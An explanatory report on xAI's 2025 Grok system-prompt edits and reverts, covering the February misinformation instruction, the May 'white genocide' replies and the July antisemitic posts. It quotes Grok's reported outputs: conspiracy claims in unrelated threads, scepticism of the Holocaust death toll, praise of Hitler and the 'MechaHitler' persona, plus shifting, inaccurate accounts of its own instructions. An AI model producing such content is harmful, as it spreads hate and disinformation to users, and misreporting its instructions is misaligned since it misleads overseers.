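# Grok's system prompt changes and reversals at xAI in 2025

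## What a system prompt is and how Grok's replies on X are produced

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. People can talk to it privately in an app and, since March 2025, publicly on X (formerly Twitter) by tagging @grok in a post or reply. The bot answers underneath. heise online reported the new feature in *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*.

Grok's replies on X depend on the model behind it and on a system prompt, which is text that the company running the product places before the user's message to set how the model should behave. Several times in 2025, xAI changed that text, or the software that delivers it, and then had to undo the change because of what Grok was posting. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes four incidents between February and July. The two that drew the most attention came in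 May, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about baseball and taxes, and in July, when it praised Hitler.

In March 2025 xAI acquired X, so one company trained the model, wrote the bot's instructions and owned the network where its replies appeared. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Musk merges SpaceX xAI ahead of potential IPO* (2026). The company became SpaceXAI that July, and in October Musk renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence, following President Trump's push to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*. The company is called xAI here because that was its name throughout 2025.

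### The bot, the app and the API

"Grok" refers to both a family of models and several products that run on them. The @grok bot replies publicly on X, while the Grok app and website are for private conversations. The company, which now uses the name SpaceXSI on its App Store listing, offers the app as a general assistant for research, coding and images. Outside developers use the API to send requests to the model from their own programs.

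The API, the bot and the app can each have a different system prompt. Developers who use the API write their own. A sample request in xAI's *Model Capabilities*, a page of its developer documentation, uses "You are a PhD-level mathematician" as the system prompt. xAI writes the prompts for the bot and the app, and began publishing them in May 2025. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), published on a Chinese developer site, reprints four of the prompt files.

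The two main prompts have little in common. The chat assistant's prompt is long and mostly practical, covering where Grok 3 is available, how to answer questions about subscription prices, and how a user can delete a remembered conversation. The bot's prompt is short. It requires a "balanced and neutral" reply of up to 750 characters in the language of the question. It also describes Grok as "extremely skeptical" and unwilling to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", language that does not appear in the assistant's prompt. The same model could therefore answer the same question differently in the app and on X, and a person who tested only the app would have learned little about the bot.

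Faults can stay within one product for the same reason. xAI wrote in its statement of 12 July 2025, preserved on the Dutch web page *Groks instructies*, that the July trouble affected no other service that used a Grok model. This is the company's own account, but it fits how the products are built.

### One reply, step by step

Suppose a user sees a photograph of a flooded street on X and writes underneath, "@grok is this real?"

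The tag starts a program that first gathers what the model will need: the question, the post with the photograph, and anything people have already written in the thread. The model may also need search results. X says on its help page that Grok can decide whether to search public posts and the web, so the model can already be involved at this stage. Engineers call the software that runs before the model and assembles its input an upstream code path ("upstream" because the text flows from there down to the model). xAI has published some of the prompts but apparently not this software. The company's GitHub page, where it appears as SpaceXAI, lists nine projects, and none of their descriptions matches it.

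Next the program fills in a template, which is fixed text with named gaps. The bot's template of May 2025, in the copy on Volcengine, has two gaps, one for the user's question and one for an "analysis" of the post prepared in an earlier step. The instructions are to treat the results in the analysis as a first-pass internet search, not as Grok's beliefs. This file alone doesn't show how the earlier step produced the analysis, or under what instructions.

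The model then receives the finished text. It has no separate memory of xAI's policies and works only from this text and its weights, the numbers set during training. It computes a likely next token (a word or piece of a word), then the next, until the reply is complete. The operator's instructions, the user's question and the argument in the thread above it all reach the model as text, and all of them affect the reply. Developers train models to give an operator's instructions more authority than a stranger's post, but this learned tendency can fail.

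Finally, the program posts the reply under the user's question. Czopek found that replies were often shorter than 450 characters, well under the template's limit. In its July statement, xAI mentions technical staff who monitor the bot's behaviour and users who send feedback, but not anyone who approves replies before they are posted. Such approval would hardly be practical at the pace of a social network.

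### What one line can do

Here is a small invented template. Words in capitals are gaps or commands for the program, and the model never sees them.

```
You answer questions that people ask under posts.
Be fair to everyone involved.
IF OLD_STYLE IS ON:
Match the tone of the thread.
END IF

Thread: THREAD
Search results: RESULTS
Question: QUESTION
```

With the OLD_STYLE switch off, the model receives this:

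```
You answer questions that people ask under posts.
Be fair to everyone involved.

Thread: Look at this street. The mayor is a crook
and the people who voted for him are vermin.
Search results: Two newspapers ran this photograph on Tuesday.
Question: is this real?
```

Switching it on adds one line to the input, "Match the tone of the thread." In a thread about baking bread, that line would do no harm and might make the bot more pleasant. In this thread the tone is contemptuous, so the line conflicts with the request to be fair, and how the model resolves the conflict depends on its training. Nobody can predict the result by reading the template, so someone has to run it on hostile threads as well as friendly ones.

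Someone might have typed the extra line into the template. Or it might have sat there for months as a deprecated instruction (old prompt text still in the code but meant to be out of use) until an unrelated update activated it. A program could also have added it to the end of the text after filling in the template, in which case the line would not appear in the template file. xAI said the July replies happened this third way, after an update to an upstream code path appended a set of deprecated instructions.

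xAI's templates use the same devices. xAI writes them in Jinja, a common language for such forms, and the chat assistant's file is full of conditions. The sentence about searching the web appears unless the program has disabled search, and the instructions about memory appear only if memory is on. The prompt uses "tapping" for a book icon if the user is on a phone and "clicking" otherwise. The template also has a gap named "dynamic_prompt", where the program can insert any text, and the published file doesn't show what that text might be.

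Alex Mahadevan, who works on AI at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". After July, xAI tested this by removing and varying instructions to see which ones brought the bad replies back. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company blamed three lines. Its statement did not include the test results, but the conclusion is consistent with what anyone can see by trying small changes of wording on a chatbot.

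### Why a prompt edit is fast

The program assembles the input anew for every reply, so once xAI's servers hold a new version of the template, every later reply to every user uses it. Nobody has to install anything, and the change can take minutes. An operator can test a new version on 1% of users first, but the mechanism doesn't require this.

Changing the model's weights takes at least days and often weeks or months. Even a modest round of extra training requires collecting examples of the behaviour the company wants, running the training on many processors, and testing the result broadly, since a change made for one purpose can affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

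In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, which xAI had just released, tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering questions on sensitive subjects. xAI changed the system prompt to stop this and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder reported in *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The prompt edit was a way to change Grok's answers immediately, but xAI's remark implies that the tendency was still in the model's weights.

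An edit to the system prompt reaches everybody quickly, whether it adds a bad instruction or corrects one.

### Ways of undoing a change

A prompt hotfix is a quick change to a live system prompt made to stop unwanted behaviour. It can be a revert, which restores an earlier version of the prompt or code, or a forward patch, which adds or rewrites instructions to counter the behaviour. In the invented example, putting back yesterday's template is a revert, while adding "Never insult anyone" is a forward patch. People often call both a "rollback", but only a revert returns to wording that has been used before. A forward patch creates a version that has never run, so its other effects are unknown until someone tests it. xAI's edit about Musk's opinions, which added new wording on subjective questions to the prompt, was a forward patch.

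A rollback, in the strict sense, returns the whole deployed system (weights, prompt and surrounding code) to a state known to have worked. Restoring only the prompt template may not fix the problem. For example, if a software update turned on the OLD_STYLE switch, restoring last week's template won't help, because the fault is in the code and that template contains the same line, which was dormant until the switch was turned on. If a new model went live on the same day, even restoring both the old template and the old code may not bring back the old behaviour, since nobody has tried them with the new weights.

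Change control means the rules for who may change a live system, who must approve the change, what tests it must pass and what record is kept. Most software companies apply these rules to their code. A prompt is easy to leave out because it looks like a paragraph of English and anyone can edit it, but changing a prompt can affect a product as much as changing its code.

Exposure time is the time between a faulty change going live and the operator withdrawing it. xAI put it at 16 hours for the July change, a figure Engadget repeated in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Most of the exposure time can pass before anyone edits the prompt, because somebody first has to notice the bad replies, connect them with a change, and decide to act. Editing the prompt quickly shortens only the time after that decision.

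A rollback threshold is a level of bad outputs, fixed in advance, at which a company must withdraw a change. It is meant to speed up the decision, since staff no longer have to argue about whether a few dozen screenshots of bad replies are a pattern. For example, a company might decide to withdraw any new version if its filters flag more than one reply in ten thousand during the first hour. These figures are invented, and a sensible threshold would depend on how often the filters raise false alarms.

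The events of 2025 raise three questions about this system. How well does a quick prompt edit work as a rollback, when the prompt is only one of the parts that produce a reply? What review does a prompt change need, when it can reach every user within minutes and its effects are hard to predict from its text? Did publishing the prompts hold xAI to account, when code can add text that the published files do not contain?

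## The unauthorised prompt edits of February and May 2025

On Sunday 23 February 2025, a few days after xAI released Grok 3, a user on X posted a line from Grok's instructions: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Latin Times (2025) reproduced the post, in which the user wrote that the line came from the part of the prompt that returns search results. If so, Grok could still answer a question about misinformation on X, but it was supposed to disregard any source that accused Musk or Trump of spreading it.

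Other users found the instruction through Grok's "Think" setting, which shows the working text the model produces before an answer, known as its chain of thought. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced this once. By Sunday morning Grok was mentioning Trump again when people asked who spread the most misinformation. The instruction hadn't fully worked even while it was in place. Euronews (2025) describes an archived conversation in which Grok disclosed the instruction and still called Musk a "notable contender".

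Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed the edit on X that day. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his explanation that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said that xAI "immediately reverted it" once users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. In another post, which Reason (2025) reprints, he described the unnamed employee as someone from OpenAI who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Euronews checked independently and found the instruction gone, but the account of the employee rests on xAI's word.

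xAI had already used the prompt for a quick repair that week. Users had shared screenshots in which Grok 3 put Trump first among Americans who deserved the death penalty. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the company added an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases, and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause. That was a forward patch. With colleagues adding lines to prevent embarrassing answers, it is easy to see how an employee might have thought that one more would help.

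It is less clear what review the February edit went through. Babuschkin wished the employee had "talked to me or asked for confirmation", which suggests that asking was optional. The Decoder reported that a review before a larger update had missed the line. Either way, xAI learned of the problem from its users. Babuschkin took this as a sign that openness worked. He wrote in a post quoted by Windows Central (2025) that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them. However, the same prompt contained an instruction that Grok should never display it. Babuschkin said this was only to keep the text from appearing in replies by accident.

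xAI didn't say when the line went live, so nobody outside can calculate the exposure time. Some later documents also put the episode in 2024, but Babuschkin's posts carry the date 23 February 2025.

### Whether the old answers came back

In May, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) looked back on this episode and claimed that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump had stayed softened even after xAI removed the line.

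The evidence comes from a test that The Decoder published on 13 April. The Decoder asked Grok who was the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. Grok had earlier named Trump and Musk, but now replied that the question was difficult and had no conclusive answer. Grok 2 and Grok 3 kept to this answer when The Decoder rephrased the question or asked follow-ups. Grok also gave a guarded answer about climate change, writing that the threat level "depends on perspective and priorities".

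This is reasonable evidence that the answers had changed by April. It would be stronger if the writer had reported the settings and the number of times they asked, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. But the writer tried several phrasings and two models, which makes a chance result less likely.

The softening that The Decoder saw probably began after the revert, some time between early March and mid-April, and may have been unrelated to the February edit. On 3 March, Euronews reported that Grok now "unequivocally" answered "Elon Musk" to the question about disinformation on X. A week earlier, Grok had given Fortune a mixed reply, saying that Musk amplified disinformation but was "not the top dog".

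The cause is unknown. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed, but the company had not yet begun publishing its prompts, so there was no official copy to check. The Decoder suggested that xAI might have retrained the model or adjusted the probabilities of its outputs. When someone asked for openness about these controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

### The replies of 14 May

Eighty days after the February revert, Grok began bringing up South Africa under unrelated posts. The United States had received a group of white South Africans as refugees that Monday, and Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had for months promoted the claim that attacks on white farmers there amount to a "white genocide". South African President Cyril Ramaphosa called the idea that white people face persecution a "completely false narrative", according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot loses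 it* (2025).

When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered that the streaming service had rebranded twice and then went on to "white genocide", according to The New York Times' *Employee's Change Caused xAI's Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (2025). Grok responded to a question about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary by explaining the supposed genocide and "Kill the Boer", an old anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers (quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*). When someone in a thread about a congressional hearing asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation, Grok gave an equivocal paragraph about Kennedy and then wrote that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real" (Thompson, 2025, *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims*).

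Journalists and researchers reproduced the replies, which rules out forged screenshots and a fault in one person's account. For Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About 'White Genocide'*, a reporter found a year-old post with a photograph of a puppy, asked "@grok is this true?" underneath, and got a paragraph on South African farm murders. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, did much the same with a picture from a dog show. CNBC got similar responses using several X accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025).

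Most of Grok's replies did not simply endorse the claim. Under the puppy post, Grok called it "highly contested", cited a group that reports high numbers of farm murders, and then cited courts and official data against it. The replies were harmful because they treated a conspiracy theory as an open debate and raised it with people who had asked about unrelated subjects, such as dogs.

The fault was also intermittent. Gizmodo asked Grok about a famous joke post on the price of candles and about a *Time* article, and got an ordinary answer both times. When a user returned to an old thread about Musk's claims and asked whether anything had changed, Grok answered that no credible evidence supported the claims. A few test questions could therefore have missed the fault.

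Golbeck thought that someone had "hard-coded" the response, because chatbot replies normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. She told Newsday (2025) that whoever did it had probably made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. Riedl, an expert quoted in a report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, thought the model might have overfitted, applying a new pattern everywhere, if xAI had trained it further on the subject. The speed of the recovery suggests that the cause was the prompt rather than retraining.

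### How long the May edit was live

xAI later dated the edit to "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on 14 May. California is on daylight time in May, so the company presumably meant local time, and The New York Times read it that way, as just after 6 a.m. Eastern. Taken literally, "PST" would put the edit an hour later and shorten every figure below by an hour.

The end is harder to date because the press reports of xAI's statement give no time for the revert. Platformer and 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) both wrote that the replies lasted a few hours, but they seem to be counting from Wednesday afternoon, when users noticed the replies. SiliconANGLE's *XAI's chatbot Grok just went on the fritz* (2025) was already describing the behaviour in the past tense that night.

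| Eastern time | Hours after the edit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 6:15 a.m. | 0 | The edit goes live, by xAI's account |
| Wednesday, noon or later | 5¾ or more | Users notice the off-topic replies (The New York Times) |
| Wednesday, 6:45 p.m. | 12½ | The puppy reply and many others have gone from X (Gizmodo) |
| Wednesday, 9:51 p.m. | 15½ | A news report uses the past tense (SiliconANGLE) |
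| Thursday morning | less than 30 | CNBC gets a different answer about Grok's instructions (NBC DFW) |

The exposure time was therefore at least about 6 hours and less than 30, and probably less than 16. Deleting old replies doesn't change the prompt, so X could have made the 6:45 p.m. deletions before or after xAI reverted the edit.

Even by the shortest estimate, the edit was live for nearly six hours before many people noticed the replies. Aric Toler, a New York Times journalist, was the first to document them publicly. Nothing in these reports indicates that xAI detected the problem earlier through its own monitoring.

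### Grok's account of its own instructions

While the replies were still appearing, many people asked Grok why it was writing them, and its explanations changed from day to day. On Wednesday it replied to CNBC that it "appears I was instructed" to address the topic, and that the likely source of the instruction "aligns with Elon Musk's influence". By Thursday morning it replied to CNBC that it "wasn't programmed" to promote such ideas. In a later answer, reproduced in The Present Age (2025), Grok attributed the replies to "an over-weighted subset of training data" and denied any directive from xAI. The company then announced that someone had changed the prompt to direct a specific response, which contradicts the training-data explanation.

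A chatbot is poorly placed to report on changes to its own prompt. It can sometimes reproduce a passage correctly, as Grok did in February, when Babuschkin confirmed the line that users had found. But it can also produce a plausible instruction that nobody wrote, and a reader can't tell the two apart from the reply alone. The model has no record of who edited the prompt or why. Once xAI removes a line, the model can no longer look it up, so a later denial, however honest it sounds, is not evidence of what the prompt said the day before.

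Grok's answers about itself can also draw on what other people have written about it. In its Wednesday answer to CNBC, Grok referred to X users' posts and news articles about the strange replies, and inferred from them that there had been "a deliberate adjustment". Journalists who quoted that answer as a confession were therefore partly repeating earlier news coverage.

According to the article *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, Grok's replies described the May edit as an instruction to "accept the narrative" of white genocide as real and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". The part about unrelated queries fits what users saw. The part about accepting the narrative fits less well because many replies called the claim contested, though this isn't decisive, since a model may follow an instruction only in part. The wording is possible, but xAI hasn't confirmed it. It would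 be more credible if separate users had extracted the same text with neutral questions before the story spread.

### xAI's statement

xAI said nothing publicly until late on Thursday 15 May. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) carries a time stamp about 42½ hours after the edit, so the explanation had come by then. The company took far longer to explain the change than to undo it.

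In its statement, xAI attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt for the @grok bot on X. It said that the change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's "internal policies and core values", and that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law reported that the company had reversed the modification, and The Decoder reported that it had restored the previous version of the prompt. Nobody outside xAI could compare the restored text with the one from before 14 May.

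The company made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team working around the clock to respond to bad replies that its automated systems missed.

xAI kept the first promise at once, at least in part, since prompts were on GitHub that Thursday. How far it kept to publication, and to review, became clearer only after the July episode. The third promise was an admission of sorts, because the existing safeguards had left it to X users to raise the alarm.

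The statement left out who had made the edit, what the added text was, and how it had got past review. VentureBeat noted the lack of names and technical detail, and PC Gamer noted that xAI hadn't said whether it would discipline the employee. The omissions are serious because an outsider who doesn't know how the edit got past review can't judge whether another check would stop the next one. For example, xAI could use software to close an unguarded route to the live prompt that a junior employee had found, but a further review step might make no difference if the person had the authority to overrule the reviewers.

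According to CNN's report, one of 22 collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072* (2025), the company spoke on Friday of a "rogue employee". None of the May coverage names the employee. Many commentators suspected Musk, or someone acting on his wishes. Riedl, for example, said he "wouldn't put it past certain individuals" to demand such a change. This is speculation based on Musk's public views and on the timing, as he had shared a video about murdered white farmers the day before. The reports cite no document or witness to support it. VentureBeat considered a disgruntled employee or a failed experiment equally possible.

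### The Holocaust reply

On Thursday 15 May, after the replies about South Africa appeared to have stopped, an X user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave the figure of around six million, attributing it to "mainstream sources", but said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", since "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also condemned the genocide. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes the exchange.

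Primary evidence for the Holocaust death toll exists. Straight Arrow News' *Musk's Grok caps off a tumultuous May* (2025), citing the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, explains that historians have compiled the figure from surviving German records, population studies before and after the war, and documents that Jews and resistance groups made at the time. The Independent (2025) reported that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes gross minimisation of the number of victims.

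More than a day later, Grok's explanation for the reply was that the edit of 14 May had caused the chatbot to "question mainstream narratives". Its explanations were inconsistent, as they had been about South Africa. Futurism (2025) quotes one reply that described the answer as "nuanced, not skeptical" and another that attributed it to a programming error. The correction still mentioned "academic debate on exact figures" (The Express Tribune, 2025).

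Several news reports repeated the explanation, and *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* attributes it to xAI, which appears to be a mistake. On 19 May, The Decoder wrote that xAI had not clarified whether the reply had anything to do with the edit. The explanation seems to have come from Grok, which had no way to verify it.

If the edit did cause the reply, the revert was incomplete. Part of the changed text might have remained in the prompt, or some of xAI's servers might still have been using the edited version on Thursday. Alternatively, the revert may have worked, and the restored prompt itself may have encouraged this kind of answer. The version on GitHub that day told the bot to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority and media. That instruction could well produce the reply the user got when applied to the Holocaust.

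The second explanation fits the evidence better. Around the same time, a user asked Grok for biographical details of the actor Timothée Chalamet, and it replied that it was "cautious about mainstream sources" on his career. The New York Times read this as Grok working as intended. In The Decoder's April test, Grok's answers had already suggested that posts labelled as misinformation might merely differ from a "mainstream narrative". The sceptical tone therefore seems to predate the edit, whichever product The Decoder was testing. xAI had published no earlier version of the bot's prompt, so the date the sceptical line was added can't be confirmed. Staff could also have added it on 14 or 15 May as part of the repair.

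On 21 May, The Decoder found Grok using mainstream academic sources for questions about both South Africa and the Holocaust, but did not establish what had changed. xAI may have altered something again, or the reply of 15 May may never have been typical. The reports all concern one answer to one user, and nobody published a count of how often Grok answered normally.

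## The antisemitic replies of July 2025, hour by hour

xAI changed the @grok bot at least twice in the days before it praised Hitler on X. On Sunday 6 July it published an edited prompt, and late on Monday 7 July it updated the software that assembles the bot's input. Reporters who covered the replies on 8 July connected them with the Sunday edit, the only change they could see. xAI didn't disclose the Monday update until it apologised at the end of the week.

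### Musk's complaints and the edit of 6 July

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this has been true since at least 2001. Musk accused the bot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a version that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025) reports that he also complained of "far too much garbage" in Grok's training.

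On 21 June, Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, meaning claims that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek found that many of the replies were plainly false, including claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced, "We have improved @Grok significantly." He wrote that users should notice a difference but didn't explain what xAI had changed.

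Over the next two days, Grok's replies offended people on both the left and the right. It wrote to one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", and to another that "Jewish executives" dominated the big Hollywood studios and that critics saw their influence as subversive. On Saturday it also wrote that cuts to the weather services by Trump and Musk had contributed to deaths in that weekend's floods in Texas.

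The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* dates the published edit to 7:01 p.m. Eastern on Sunday. The new lines included these instructions:

- Research questions about the news, statistics or matters of opinion in depth, with sources from every side.
- "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and don't repeat this to the user.
- Do "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they are "well substantiated".
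- Never mention the instructions or the bot's tools unless a user asks directly.

The reply about Jewish executives came before xAI published these lines. The lines may already have been live on Saturday, or xAI may have made another change for Friday's announcement and never published it. Grok might also have written the same thing a week earlier if somebody had asked. The publication time doesn't show which explanation is right because, as Willison pointed out, xAI posted its prompts to GitHub by hand, so an edit could go live before or after it appeared there. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, dated the change to Monday.

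There is good evidence that the Sunday edit changed Grok's political answers. Reporters at The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, supplying the prompts that xAI had used at different dates. According to The Decoder, Grok with the mid-May prompt wouldn't say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics", but with the July prompt it blamed the left. Monday's code update to the bot on X can't explain the difference, because the reporters didn't go through the bot.

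### The replies of 8 July

According to xAI, the code update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific on Monday (2 a.m. Tuesday in New York) and added a set of old instructions to the bot's prompt.

Quiroz-Gutierrez's article appeared at 10:53 a.m. Eastern, nearly nine hours later. It describes a shift to the right, with Grok citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, but does not mention Hitler. Either the worst replies came later in the day or few people had noticed them yet.

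The best documented replies concern the Texas floods, which had killed children at a Christian summer camp. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called the dead children "future fascists". Grok claimed that a woman in a video screenshot was the account's owner, and remarked on her surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic meme. The identification was apparently wrong. NPR found what looked like the same video on TikTok from 2021 and no sign that the woman was connected to the account. When users asked what Grok had meant, it replied that the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and repeated a series of stereotypes about Jews.

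Far-right users noticed Grok's replies. Andrew Torba, founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, wrote that "incredible things are happening". Under his post, a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", and Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". When asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

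Peters's *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise* quotes another reply, in which Grok listed Hitler's "solutions" for America's problems. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and later claimed this was satire. JNS's *Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content* reports that Grok wrote antisemitic rhymes in response to a photograph of eight Jewish men, including the commentator Ben Shapiro and Representative Jerry Nadler.

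Grok's abuse extended beyond Jews and beyond English. In Polish, it posted obscene insults about Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other politicians. In Turkish, it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Some users also named a Minnesota lawyer and got Grok to write detailed fantasies of breaking into his home and raping him.

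Many of these users were trying to provoke the bot. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts had goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and the question under Torba's post invited the answer it got. But Grok seems to have added the first remark about the surname on its own, and Engadget noted that some of the other Nazi references were also unprompted. Journalists were working from screenshots, many of posts that X had since deleted, and nobody published a count, so the share of the bot's replies that day that were abusive is unknown.

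### How xAI stopped the replies

This table puts the events of Monday night and Tuesday in order. "xAI" in the last column means the company's statement of 12 July.

| Pacific time | Eastern time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, about 11 p.m. | Tuesday, about 2 a.m. | The code update goes live | xAI |
| Tuesday, before noon | Before 3 p.m. | xAI notices the replies and starts to investigate | xAI, which gives only "the morning" |
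| About 3 p.m. | About 6 p.m. | Grok describes its earlier posts as an "unacceptable error" | Czopek |
| 3:13 p.m. | 6:13 p.m. | xAI disables the bot | xAI |
| About 4 p.m. | About 7 p.m. | The Grok account announces that xAI is removing posts | Czopek |
| By 6:50 p.m. | By 9:50 p.m. | The "politically incorrect" line has gone from the published prompt | Peters |

xAI's figure of 16 hours matches its own timeline, which runs from 11 p.m. to 3:13 p.m., or 16 hours and 13 minutes. The timeline also fits NPR's report that Grok appeared to stop giving text answers by Tuesday afternoon and Engadget's report that the pause came in the evening, since the two reports give the same moment in different time zones.

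The figure needs qualifying because xAI's statement describes the bot as disabled from 3:13 p.m., but at first only the text replies seem to have stopped. Peters, whose article quotes the 7 p.m. announcement, wrote that Grok was still answering users with images. NPR reported that the images later stopped too but didn't give a time.

The 16 hours cover only the code update. The Sunday edit was in effect for about two days, if it went live when xAI published it.

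xAI's timeline also implies a delay between noticing the problem and acting on it. If staff saw the bad replies on Tuesday morning in California, at least three hours and 13 minutes passed before they turned the bot off. The company wrote that it began investigating immediately, but the bot could go on posting while it did so.

The first containment step, deleting posts, probably began before the shutdown, since Grok's reply at around 6 p.m. Eastern described the offending post as "swiftly deleted". The same reply attributed the post to "an earlier model iteration", which conflicts with xAI's later explanation that the model was not at fault.

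An announcement followed an hour later, presumably written by staff, since the bot had stopped answering in text by then. It acknowledged Grok's recent posts and said xAI was "actively working to remove" the inappropriate ones and had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This sounds like a filter on the bot's replies, but the company gave no details. Newsday dates the announcement to early Wednesday, probably because of a time difference. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) places it on Tuesday and is time-stamped 9:08 p.m. Eastern that day.

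xAI also took the "politically incorrect" line out of the published prompt on Tuesday evening. If it removed the line from the live prompt at the same time, this can't have been what stopped the text replies, because the bot was already off. The line belonged to Sunday's edit, whereas xAI later blamed the instructions that Monday's update had added. The company put the line back a week later.

On Wednesday 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", and that xAI was addressing this. That explanation fits the antisemitic replies that users had tried to elicit, but not those that Grok had produced without such prompting. He didn't mention a code update.

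Late the same evening, xAI went ahead with the launch of Grok 4, which it had planned before the incident. Musk had scheduled the livestream for 11 p.m. Eastern, less than 29 hours after the shutdown. He claimed that the new model had a post-graduate level of knowledge in "every subject" but conceded that it might at times lack common sense.

xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" late on Friday night according to Engadget, and on Saturday 12 July according to JNS. Both can be right, since late Friday in California is already Saturday in New York. The apology included xAI's first description of the code update. The company said it had removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", which means reorganising the software, and that it would publish the bot's new prompt. The explanation came about four days after the update went live, more than twice as long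 as xAI had taken in May.

By then Grok was posting again. Some users complained about the fix and wanted "MechaHitler" back. Grok replied to one of them that the character had been "a bug-induced nightmare".

### Official reactions

A Turkish criminal court acted first, ordering the country's telecommunications authority early on Wednesday 9 July to restrict Grok under Turkey's internet law. The Ankara public prosecutor had requested the order. It seems to have been narrower than the ban on Grok that Newsday reported. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the court was blocking a series of Grok's messages on X that it considered insulting to Erdoğan and to Islamic values, and NPR wrote that Turkey had blocked "some access".

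On the same day, Poland's digital minister and deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report Grok to the European Commission so that it could investigate and, if necessary, fine X. EU law requires large social networks to protect their users and allows heavy fines if they don't. Gawkowski told the broadcaster RMF FM that "we're entering a higher level of hate speech, which is controlled by algorithms".

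Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, also resigned that Wednesday. Some coverage mentioned her resignation alongside Grok's replies, but she gave no sign that Grok was the reason, and Dawn reported that there was no known connection.

The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, called Grok's behaviour "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic, plain and simple" and urged AI companies to employ experts on extremist language. The group had defended Musk earlier in the year, when many other Jewish organisations criticised him.

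### The government contracts

On Monday 14 July, six days after the replies, xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received similar contracts. xAI also announced that it had joined the General Services Administration (GSA) schedule, a list of suppliers from which federal agencies can buy.

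A second arrangement between xAI and the GSA reportedly fell through. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed partnerships with the agency in August, and Wired reported that xAI had been due to get one too. Two of Wired's sources believed the GSA dropped the plan because of Grok's antisemitic remarks.

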